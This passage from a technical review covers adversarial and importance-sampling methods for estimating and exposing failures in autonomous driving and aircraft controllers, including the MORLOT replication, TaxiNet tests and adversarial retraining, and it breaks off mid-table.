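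Delecki and colleagues tested this on four systems, three of them vehicles. One was a car at a pedestrian crossing, modelled on the test by Koren and colleagues. Another was a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when an intruding aircraft approaches. The third was an automatic system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground by rolling the wings level and then pulling up. Each method had 50,000 episodes per trial, in which random testing would expect only one to three failures. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true rate, which the team measured with 10 million random episodes:

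| System | Steps per episode | True failures per 100,000 episodes | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crossing | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method used the same distribution of disturbances in every state. This is a poor fit for the F-16 because the timing of the disturbances matters. The state-dependent adversary increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

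The study reports errors rather than acceleration factors, but the factors can be estimated roughly from the table. The error of random testing is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so random testing would need about 9 times as many episodes to match the new method on aircraft collision avoidance and about 70 times as many on the F-16. With only ten trials of each method, these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

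### Changing only the moves that matter

Traffic has far more variables than these examples because dozens of drivers may each make a choice every second. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues solve the problem of multiplying weights by changing the probabilities of very few of these choices. Most drivers follow a model of natural driving nearly all the time, so their factors in the weight equal 1. At selected moments, one vehicle becomes more likely to make a dangerous move. This can work because most crashes involve few vehicles. Feng and colleagues cite US figures for 2018, in which crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of motor vehicle crash deaths.

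To choose the vehicle and the moment, the program computes a value for every possible move:

criticality = natural probability of the move × probability that it leads to a crash

The controller is a black box, so the second factor comes from a substitute model of how it drives. Suppose a neighbouring car has a 0.1% chance of cutting in during the next second, and this would cause a crash 20% of the time. The criticality of that move is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. If no other vehicle has a higher total criticality, the program might raise the chance of a cut-in to 50%. An episode where the car cuts in then gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and one where it stays in its lane gets 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2.

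Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Liu and others published in *Nature* in 2023, trains a neural network to set these probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles because nearly all the training data is uneventful driving. The dense version removes the uneventful moments and trains only on the critical ones.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why it helps to remove uneventful moments from the training data. At each training step, the program estimates from a sample of data how to adjust the network. If uneventful moments contribute nothing to this adjustment on average, they only add noise, and removing them leaves the average unchanged. If critical moments make up 1 in 10,000 of the data, removing the rest cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 10,000. This assumes that individual contributions are about equally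 large in critical and uneventful moments, which Liu and Feng consider approximately true early in training. The factor applies to the variance during training, not to the number of test miles saved.

Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000. The team drove real cars among simulated vehicles on test tracks in Ann Arbor and Ypsilanti. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator built on this work, reports a speedup of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

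These factors are much larger than the 14 and 34 of Uesato and colleagues, but that doesn't mean the method is a thousand times better. Ordinary testing takes longer to find failures in a car that crashes once in a million miles than in one that crashes on one track in a thousand, so there is more time to save.

In October 2026, the Michigan group published a complete test procedure based on this approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The procedure starts with simulated human drivers who occasionally overlook one of the six vehicles nearest to them, and adjusts how often this happens until the simulated crashes match real ones. After this adjustment, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The procedure then makes dangerous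 moves by one critical vehicle more likely, and weights the results.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the procedure to Autoware. In about 3,500 episodes, each up to one lap of a simulated town, the estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the figure excludes any crashes that perception errors would cause.

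Testing a controller that crashes this often is also a weak demonstration of importance sampling, because at one crash every 332 miles, random testing would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles.

The test also exposed faults that Autoware's developers could act on. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in certain positions relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

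In a separate test with settings fixed in advance, Autoware hit a pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs. This figure cannot be converted into crashes per mile because Liu and colleagues chose cases to cover different levels of risk and sampled the risky ones more densely. They used the fixed settings to check whether Autoware had a particular skill, and the adversary that acts at every step to estimate how often it crashes.

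### When the sampler misses a type of failure

Suppose the car in the fog example also fails once in 1,000 runs in clear weather, so its true failure rate is about 0.002. A tester who simulates only fog would still get 0.001, half the true rate. The standard error calculated from 1,000 such runs would be about 0.0001, so the wrong estimate would look precise. More fog runs would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

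Simulating clear weather in half the runs makes the estimate correct on average, but the estimate from a single test is still likely to be wrong. On average, 500 runs produce only 0.5 clear-weather failures. In 61% of such tests none occurs, and the estimate stays near 0.001, which makes the car look safer than it is. If one occurs, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.003.

In the pendulum test by Delecki and colleagues, the pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, and they varied so little over ten trials that repeating the test would not have revealed the error. In the aircraft test, the same method favoured intruders that approached from below. A different method that used reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances gave estimates that were on average 91% too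 low for both aircraft systems.

The estimated failure rate can be wrong even when a high share of runs fail. Moss and colleagues tested their algorithm on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, and switched off some of its three rules. When the algorithm only sampled the predicted failure region, 71% of runs failed, but the estimated rate was off by 22%. With all three rules, only 30% of runs failed and the error was 4%. The rule that explores uncertain conditions produced few failures by itself, but leaving it out made the estimate much worse.

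Some failure regions are easy to miss because nearby safe runs show little sign of them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three failure regions, where the score changes abruptly near the third. A sampler that concentrates on conditions near those already classified as dangerous tends to overlook this third region. The paper's method gives more probability to distant conditions and adjusts how many regions it covers, which significantly improved the estimates.

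Testers can also draw a fixed share of runs from the natural distribution. If that share is 10%, no run's weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected failure cannot dominate the estimate. But in a test of 1,000 runs, only 100 would come from the natural distribution, and those 100 will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a more direct remedy, which is to find the most likely failure in each dangerous region and sample from a mixture of distributions, one around each failure. This covers only the regions that an earlier search has found, so if that search keeps finding one type of failure, as adaptive stress testing sometimes does, the estimated failure rate will also be too low.

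## Does acting at every step find more than fixing the settings in advance?

In a deterministic simulator with a known starting state, a fixed script can reproduce any failure that a reacting adversary finds. Reacting during the run can therefore find additional failures only when part of the simulation varies outside the tester's control. Choosing disturbances one step at a time may also find failures in fewer runs, but this advantage comes from the search method and doesn't require the disturbances to respond to the system under test.

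### Randomness that the tester does not control

Suppose an aircraft on final approach drifts left or right with equal probability, and the tester cannot control which. The landing fails if the next gust pushes the aircraft further the same way. A script that fixes the gust's direction in advance makes half of the landings fail, whichever direction it uses. An adversary that observes the drift and then picks a gust in the same direction makes all of them fail.

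Let ω be the drift, x the gust, and c(x, ω) the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With E as the average over drifts, the best fixed gust achieves

max over x of E[c(x, ω)] = 1/2

and the best reacting adversary achieves

E[max over x of c(x, ω)] = 1

The best reacting adversary can never do worse than the best script, because it could follow the script. The gap widens with every random event. If ten drifts follow one another and the landing fails only when each gust matches its drift, a fixed script causes a failure once in 1,024 runs on average, while the reacting adversary causes one every time.

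An optimiser that runs both gusts many times will correctly estimate that each causes a failure half the time, but it won't find a better fixed gust, because none exists.

The advantage disappears if the tester can set the random seed that determines the drift, because the drift then becomes one more setting to search over. It also disappears if the adversary observes the drift only after choosing the gust. A script written before the run also makes every landing fail if it contains a rule such as "gust in the direction of the drift". The advantage therefore comes from the gust responding to the aircraft, whether or not an algorithm is learning during the episode.

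A tester who needs only one example of the failure finds it in two runs on average with a fixed gust, and in one run with a gust that reacts. With ten drifts, reacting saves about a thousand runs.

### Savings from building an episode step by step

Corso and colleagues describe methods borrowed from robot path planning. One of them, the rapidly exploring random tree, returns to states that the simulation has already reached and tries new disturbances from there, as Go-Explore does. If the first 40 steps of a 50-step episode lead to a near miss, the tree can try a different ending by loading the state after step 40 and simulating only the last ten steps. A search over complete scripts has to simulate all 50 steps again.

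Most of these methods need a simulator that can load a saved state or replay earlier steps exactly, so they handle randomness poorly. They save simulation time by reusing the beginnings of episodes, which doesn't require the adversary to react to the system being tested. Tests of the flight management system showed a similar effect, with tree search finding far more failures than the other methods even though the waypoints could not change in response to the predictor.

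Scoring every step can also reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the car crashes only if the adversary picks the right one of ten disturbances at each of five steps. There are 100,000 possible sequences, so a search that uses only whether the car crashed needs about 50,000 runs on average. If a score after each step shows whether the choice was right, 50 tries are enough. But an optimiser over fixed settings benefits about as much if its final score counts the right choices. If the score at each step is misleading, a step-wise learner can do worse than random testing.

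### MORLOT and the uncounted collisions

Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, compared an adversary that acts at every step with searches over fixed sequences. They tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and lidar and was then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. The car drove one straight route, one with a left turn and one with a right turn, behind another vehicle and near a pedestrian.

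The testers tried to make the car break six requirements. It had to stay in its lane, avoid the vehicle in front, avoid the pedestrian, avoid static objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time and obey red lights. At each step, their program could take one of 17 actions. Most were small changes, such as raising the front vehicle's throttle by 0.1, turning its steering by 0.01 or thickening the fog slightly.

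Their adversary, MORLOT, uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future reward, which the program corrects after every step:

Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, x′) − Q(s, x)]

Here r is the reward the adversary has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over all actions x′ available in that state. The discount γ was 0.9, and α, which limits how much a single experience changes the estimate, was 0.01. MORLOT keeps a separate table for each requirement. At each step, it uses the table for the requirement with the highest latest reward among those the car has not yet broken. For a requirement not to hit an object, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to the object, or 1,000,000 if the car hits it.

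Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random testing and with two genetic algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, which search for a set of tests that together break as many requirements as possible. The genetic algorithms fixed the whole sequence of up to 2,500 actions before each run. Each method got ten four-hour attempts per route. MORLOT broke significantly more requirements than the other three on every route, and the genetic algorithms did no better than random testing.

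The genetic algorithms were unlikely to succeed in this set-up because they could test so few of the possible action sequences. One simulation took five minutes on average, so four hours allowed about 48 runs, or eight generations of six tests. With 17 actions at each of 2,500 steps, the number of possible sequences has more than 3,000 digits. A genetic algorithm had far fewer possibilities to search with the AV-FUZZER scripts described earlier, which used a few coarse manoeuvres.

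Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random testing, with the same four hours but 20 attempts per route. While reading the original program, they found a configuration option named "RL" that changes how the program detects violations. They ran random testing with the option on, which was the default, and off. The table shows the average number of violations per attempt:

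| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, option off | Random testing, option on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the option on, after every step the program reads a file of violations reported by the simulator's sensors and then deletes it. This suits MORLOT, but in random testing the program checks the file only at the end of an episode, when the earlier reports are gone. It then relied on a calculated distance between the two objects, which often stayed slightly above zero when they touched, so it did not count collisions that random testing had caused.

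With the option off, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly in how many requirements they broke or how quickly they broke them. The random tester is open loop, meaning it picks each action without using the state, so MORLOT's ability to react to the state gave it no measurable advantage.

### Why MORLOT did not learn

Q-learning passes credit back to the steps that set up a crash only if the adversary revisits the same states. Suppose the front vehicle brakes and the car hits it. With a learning rate of α = 0.01, the reward of 1,000,000 raises the Q-table entry for that last action from 0 to 10,000. The action before it gets credit only if the adversary later returns to the earlier state, takes the same action and arrives in the same next state.

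Giamattei and colleagues found that the number of rows in MORLOT's table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, so the adversary rarely saw a state twice. Haq and colleagues describe dividing the road into a 10-by-10 grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place. But according to the replication, the program joined the unrounded values of all 19 state variables into one string, so a tiny difference in any of them created a new row.

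Rounding alone would probably not have been enough. On the scales that Haq and colleagues describe, rain, fog and lighting have 102,541 combinations before counting positions or speeds, and four hours of testing allow at most about 120,000 steps.

The rule for choosing between the tables also caused a problem. After MORLOT had broken the easier requirements, the highest remaining reward was usually the one for distance from static objects. No method made the car hit a static object in any attempt, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on a requirement it never broke.

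### Whether the option also affected the genetic algorithms

Haq and colleagues ran random testing, MOSA and FITEST 30 times each, and none of the three found a collision with the front vehicle or a red-light violation. The researchers concluded that only MORLOT could control the front vehicle well enough to cause these failures.

The replication contradicts this explanation for random testing. With the option on, random testing again recorded no collisions with the front vehicle and no red-light violations. With it off, the same random actions caused an average of 1.50 collisions with the front vehicle per attempt on the straight route, 9.20 on the left turn and 0.45 on the right turn.

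MOSA and FITEST show the same pattern of zeros, which suggests that the program was not counting their collisions either. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the two algorithms, so this is unconfirmed, and eight generations may have been too few to find collisions. Even so, the original experiment is only weak evidence that a step-wise adversary beats a search over fixed sequences.

### A neural network in place of the table

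Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and gives similar estimates for similar states. It had only one requirement to break, that the car not hit the vehicle in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, and on the straight route it found its first collision an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing. The table was still no better than random testing, even with a single requirement.

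The reward explains much of the result on the left turn. Most collisions there happened after the front vehicle hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped partly in the car's lane. The network earned reward at every step for keeping the front vehicle close to the car, so it learned to steer that vehicle back towards the car, which rarely led to a crash.

Random testing did well on this route because the obstacle lay straight ahead of the starting point and random steering stays almost straight. In 100 steps, it makes about 12 steering changes of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is full lock. Most of them cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about 0.03.

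In the longer version of *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, the team tested the network on two more requirements. The table compares its number of violations with that of random testing:

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the front vehicle | more | fewer | more |
| Stay in the lane | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
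| Avoid the pedestrian | fewer | no significant difference | fewer |

The network was significantly better in two of the nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. It tended to do better where random testing rarely succeeded. Random testing caused 11 collisions with the front vehicle per attempt on the left turn, but only about one on the straight route and less than one on the right turn. Only the network made the car leave its lane on the right turn, but it did so in 2 of 20 attempts, which is too few to be statistically significant.

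If this pattern holds more widely, a reacting adversary would be most useful against mature controllers, which rarely fail in random tests. But the evidence comes from one driving system on three short routes.

The method that caused more collisions also did not find more kinds of fault. On all three routes, both methods exposed the same weakness, TransFuser's failure to avoid a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. An engineer would learn this from the first few crashes with either method.

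Giamattei and colleagues recommend giving the adversary larger decisions. It could hold each action for several steps, or choose manoeuvres such as "overtake" and "change lane" and leave the throttle and steering to a separate program. They also suggest describing vehicles by their relative positions, so that the adversary recognises the same situation at different places on the route. Using manoeuvres should also help methods that fix the settings in advance, because a script made of manoeuvres would have far fewer possibilities to search.

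### Two tests of aircraft taxiing

Two research groups used the flight simulator X-Plane to test neural networks that steer an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. One group fixed the conditions before each run, and the other used adaptive stress testing.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used the VerifAI toolkit to test TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to the line, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The tests varied six settings: two coordinates for the starting position, the starting direction, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten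 seconds and stay there.

TaxiNet failed so often that the team could find failures by testing randomly chosen settings, without an optimiser or an adversary. In more than 4,000 of these tests, TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2%, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

Plotting the robustness value against each setting helped explain the failures. TaxiNet consistently performed badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings are hard to see.

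The failures between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky were harder to explain, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared. They also reran the failures with the aircraft's true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused the failures, not the steering controller.

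Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built their own small network for a simulated Cessna 208B. The network received one image per second, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre after 20 seconds.

The adversary then altered the image at every step. Choosing a change for each of the 128 pixels would have made the search very large, so the adversary chose only a steering direction and a limit on how much any pixel could change. A verification program called Marabou used the network's weights to find which pixel changes within that limit would turn the steering furthest in that direction. This reduced each decision from 128 numbers to one, but the method no longer treated the network as a black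 box.

Moving more than 10 metres from the centre counted as a failure. When each pixel could change by up to 2.7% of the full brightness range, tree search found no failure. At 2.8% it found one that took 26 steps, and at 4% one that took 11. The search assigned the 11-step failure a higher likelihood because the stronger disturbance needed to last less than half as many steps.

Tree search did not always find the most likely failure available to it, and allowing more choices at each step made the search harder. With a limit of 3.5% and two choices per step, full strength in either direction, it found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. Julian and colleagues then allowed three, four or six choices, including the original two. The earlier failure was still possible, but the best failures the search found were much less likely, with log-likelihoods between −214 and −250.

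The two systems are too different for their results to show which method finds more:

| | Fremont and colleagues | Julian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Boeing's TaxiNet | the team's own small network |
| What varied | starting position and direction, clouds, rain, time of day | camera image, once a second |
| Failure | not within 1.5 m of the centreline after the first 10 s | more than 10 m from the centre |
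| Result | 44.8% of random runs failed | failures once pixels could change by 2.8% |

The 400 ordinary simulations also covered milder conditions than the TaxiNet tests. They ran only between 9 am and 3 pm, which excludes the early morning, and the aircraft started at most 5 metres from the centre instead of 8. The small network received images adjusted to the same average brightness, which should make it less sensitive to the time of day.

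Each method suited the disturbances it was used to find. The time of day and the position of a shadow barely change in 30 seconds, so an adversary would gain little by choosing them again at every step. But six fixed settings cannot describe a disturbance that changes with every image.

Julian and colleagues wanted to know how the network would cope with skid marks, puddles and paint spots, but a real skid mark is unlikely to match the worst possible pattern of pixel changes second after second. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found could easily arise in reality, unlike those caused by altering individual pixels. In early tests, they also placed a tyre mark on the runway, and it had almost no effect on TaxiNet.

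Julian and colleagues assumed a deterministic simulator, so any advantage over a fixed sequence in their test came from the search. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same controller with the same disturbances. Their taxiing problem is a suitable benchmark, since *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) also uses it, with the same type of aircraft, runway and camera position, to demonstrate a formal proof method.

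### What happens to a fixed attack when the car can react

A script that works against a car on a recorded path may miss a car that brakes. Wang and colleagues measured the size of this effect for KG-ASG, which plans the attackers' paths in advance, using a recorded or predicted path for the car under attack. They then ran 500 traffic scenes with three controllers that could respond:

| Car under attack | Success of the first attack | Success with up to five retries |
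|---|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded path | 92.6% | not applicable |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Cruise controller | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| Learned "Expert" controller | 39.0% | 53.0% |

Letting the car react cut the attack success rate by about half or more. The seven other attack methods in the comparison also succeeded less often against a learned driving policy than against the recorded path. CAT's success rate, for example, fell from 91% to 30%, and SAGE's from 76% to 28%. A method called SEAL did worse than both CAT and SAGE against the recorded path but slightly better than either against the learned policy, so tests on replayed traffic are a poor guide to which attack works best on a car that can respond.

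Wang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly, because a reacting car may brake or steer out of danger. Part of the drop therefore comes from good driving. A perfect driver would avoid every avoidable crash, so failing against one would not make an attack a bad test.

After a failed attack, KG-ASG uses the path the car actually drove to determine whether it escaped by braking, steering or arriving at a different time, then plans new paths for the attackers. For instance, if the car braked early, the next attack reveals the danger later. This is still a search over fixed scripts, but each retry uses a better prediction of the car's response.

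Of the scenes where the first attack had failed, the retries succeeded in about 15% with the Intelligent Driver Model, 13% with the cruise controller and 23% with the learned controller. They raised the average computing time per scene from 5.5 to 10.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues compared the retries with a single attempt, not with five uninformed attempts, so some of the gain may come from trying more often.

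These results show how much less effective a fixed attack is when its prediction of the car's behavior is wrong. KG-ASG never changes its plan during a run, so we can't tell from them how much of that loss an adversary that acts during the run would recover.

### Other comparisons with the same budget

In the AV-FUZZER tests, fixed scripts produced more than twice as many safety violations as an adversary that used reinforcement learning to act at every step. A better-designed adversary might have closed this gap, because a reinforcement learner's results depend heavily on its reward, its actions and its description of the state, as MORLOT's problems show.

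In tests of ACAS X, tree search found near mid-air collisions where random simulation with the same computing time found none, but the comparison did not include a method that optimises settings fixed in advance.

The clearest evidence for reacting to the current state comes from Delecki and colleagues, who estimated failure rates for four systems. With the same number of episodes, the adversary that adapted its disturbances to the state had a smaller average error on all four than the cross-entropy method, which did not.

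Estimating a failure rate suits a reacting adversary even if the simulator is deterministic. The tester has to keep drawing disturbances at random, so the early draws lead to a different situation in each episode. An adversary that observes the state can adjust its disturbances to each situation, as it did on the F-16, while the cross-entropy method cannot.

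## Retraining controllers against the failures found

Engineers can use the failures an adversary finds both to evaluate a controller and to improve it. If the controller is a neural network, the simplest way to improve it is to add the failures to its training data and train it a little further, as Fremont and colleagues did with the taxiing system. Engineers can also alternate between training the controller and training the adversary, so that each new version of the controller faces attacks aimed at its current weaknesses.

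### Fine-tuning on found failures

After using AutoFuzz to find collisions, Zhong and colleagues tried to repair one of the systems they had tested, a neural network that drives from camera images. For each of four traffic situations, they picked 200 collisions at random, used 100 for retraining and kept the other 100 for testing.

A collision shows that the network drove badly but not what it should have done, so the team had a second program drive the 100 retraining cases. This teacher follows hand-written rules and gets the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. The team kept only the runs that the teacher completed safely, took two camera images per second from them, and trained the network on about 2,000 images in a single pass.

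| Situation | Retraining cases the teacher completed | Held-out failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn behind a slowing car | 64 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Left turn, no traffic lights | 47 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Straight across a junction, no traffic lights | 91 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Lane change | 64 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Using a teacher also removes unavoidable crashes, since the teacher cannot complete those cases either. But it removes avoidable crashes too if the teacher drives badly, and on the left turn the teacher failed in more than half of the cases.

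The held-out failures came from the same search in the same four situations as the training failures, so they are a fairly easy test. Zhong and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, report no results for the retrained network in ordinary traffic. They also didn't run AutoFuzz again on the retrained network, which could have shown whether retraining had created new failures.

### Training the controller and the adversary in turn

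Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats training as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. If J is the controller's average total reward, the adversary's is −J, and the aim is to find

max over controllers of (min over adversaries of J)

This is the controller that does best against its own worst adversary. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, used the following procedure:

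1. Give the controller and the adversary neural networks with random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary's weights. Run the simulator with both networks acting at every step, and record the results.
3. Update the controller to increase its reward.
4. Freeze the controller's weights, run the simulator again, and update the adversary to reduce the controller's reward.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

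The controller and the adversary may keep changing in response to each other without settling. Suppose an aircraft can prepare for a gust from the left, from the right, or from neither side. It drifts 1 metre if it prepared for the correct side, 9 metres if it prepared for the wrong side, and 4 metres if it prepared for neither. Preparing for neither is safest, because the drift is never more than 4 metres. But if each player always switched to its best reply, the controller would prepare for the left, the adversary would send gusts from the right, the controller would then prepare for the right, and the cycle would continue. Marquis and colleagues trained both networks with proximal policy optimisation, which limits each update. This makes the swings less abrupt but doesn't guarantee that they stop.

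### A small aircraft with an uncertain aerodynamic model

Marquis and colleagues simulated a 4.9 kg uncrewed aircraft with a 2.1-metre wingspan. It had to follow figure-of-eight paths at about 21 m/s, in gusts and a steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s. Six aerodynamic coefficients determine the forces along the aircraft's three axes and the moments that rotate it about them. Engineers estimate these coefficients from flight data, so the values are never exact.

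The adversary shifts all six coefficients 25 times a second, in response to how far the aircraft has strayed from its path. Limits derived from flight data restrict both the size of each shift and how fast it can change. For example, the shift in the vertical force coefficient can be up to 0.087 in either direction and can change by about 0.06 per step. The rate limits are fairly loose, because the adversary can move any coefficient from one extreme to the other in three or four steps (at most 0.16 seconds). In one plotted flight, the adversary mostly kept the coefficients at their limits and switched some of them back and forth as the aircraft came out of a turn.

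For comparison, the team trained other controllers with random shifts within the same limits. It trained four controllers for each method and training length and flew each one 1,000 times. The adversary in these tests had trained against a separate, model-based controller, so none of the learned controllers had encountered it before.

| Training | Rounds | Mean distance from the path | Average of each flight's largest distance |
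|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random shifts | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, the controllers trained against an adversary performed worst, probably because they had to learn to fly while already under attack. By 500 rounds they performed best, with a larger improvement in the biggest deviations (27%) than in the mean (15%), as one would hope from training on bad cases.

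Four controllers per method is a small sample, but after 500 rounds, all four trained against an adversary did better on both measures than any of the four trained with random shifts. If the method made no difference, a result this favourable to adversarial training would occur about once in 70 experiments. Training an adversary also doubles the simulated flying, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, because the controllers trained with random shifts did not improve between 100 and 500 rounds.

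The team then trained one controller against an adversary for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a model-based controller. Engineers had designed the model-based controller from 25 simplified models of the aircraft, one for each combination of turn and climb.

| Shifts during the test | Learned controller: mean | Learned controller: largest | Model-based: mean | Model-based: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
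| Random | 2.29 m | 6.50 m | 4.98 m | 9.90 m |
| Adversary | 2.77 m | 8.02 m | 5.96 m | 12.12 m |

The learned controller roughly halved the mean error under both kinds of shift. However, the team did not train a controller with random shifts for 1,000 rounds, so the improvement may come more from long training than from the adversary. The team also didn't compare the two training methods under random shifts, so the results don't show whether adversarial training reduces accuracy in more ordinary flight. Marquis and colleagues warn against generalising from their rewards and settings, and have not yet tested the controller on a real aircraft.

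### Adversarial training for self-driving cars

CAT and SAGE, two of the attack methods that lost much of their force when the car could react, also serve to train driving policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, call their method closed-loop adversarial training. For each episode, the program takes a recorded traffic scene from Waymo's data, and a traffic model proposes 32 paths for one opposing vehicle. The program compares them with the car's last five drives through the same scene and picks the path with the highest score:

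score = probability of the path × probability that it hits the car

For example, a path with a probability of 0.3 that would have hit the car in one of five equally likely drives scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A path with a probability of 0.1 that would have hit the car in four of them scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the program picks the second path. The actual formula also gives slightly less weight to later collisions. The car then drives the scene, learns from the result, and adds the drive to its record.

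The "closed loop" here is between training and the choice of attacks. The opposing vehicle's path is fixed before each episode, so within the episode the attack is open loop. Zhang and colleagues trained cars in four ways and tested them on 100 new scenes, with the recorded traffic and with CAT's attacks:

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT's attacks |
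|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks written by simple rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| CAT's attacks, prepared before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT's attacks, updated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

Updating the attacks as the car improved made it safer both under attack and in recorded traffic, with almost no loss of progress along the route. Training on the rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the car completed about ten percentage points less of its route. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop, which crash rates alone would not reveal, to excessive caution.

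In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect when they tested cars under attack by SAGE. The car trained on rule-based attacks averaged 6.0 m/s, compared with 8.8 m/s for one trained on recorded traffic.

SAGE tries to prevent this by starting gently. It has two versions of a traffic model, one trained to favour realistic driving and the other to favour collisions, and blends their weights:

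θ = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_adversarial

Training raises λ gradually and makes attacks more frequent. Nie and colleagues report that the resulting car also had the best overall results in recorded traffic. *Adv-BMT* (2025) uses a simpler method to preserve performance in ordinary driving. It adds one collision scene for every recorded scene, so half of the training scenes remain ordinary.

### Attacks that the car can learn from

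If an attack makes a crash unavoidable, the car gets the same penalty whatever it does. It then learns nothing about which action was better, or learns to avoid traffic altogether. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such attacks from training. They had a rule-based expert drive the generated scenes, and retrained the attack generator to prefer those in which the expert escaped. The share of attacks that the expert could not escape fell from about 4% to 0.1%. But the expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, so a car without that knowledge may still be unable to escape some of the remaining attacks.

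They also trained a network to predict the car's chance of success, p, in each scene, and chose scenes in proportion to 1 − p. A scene with a predicted success rate of 40% therefore comes up six times as often as one with 90%. The table gives results for 98 new scenes:

| Training | Crashes, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crashes, attacks | Route completed, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
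| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
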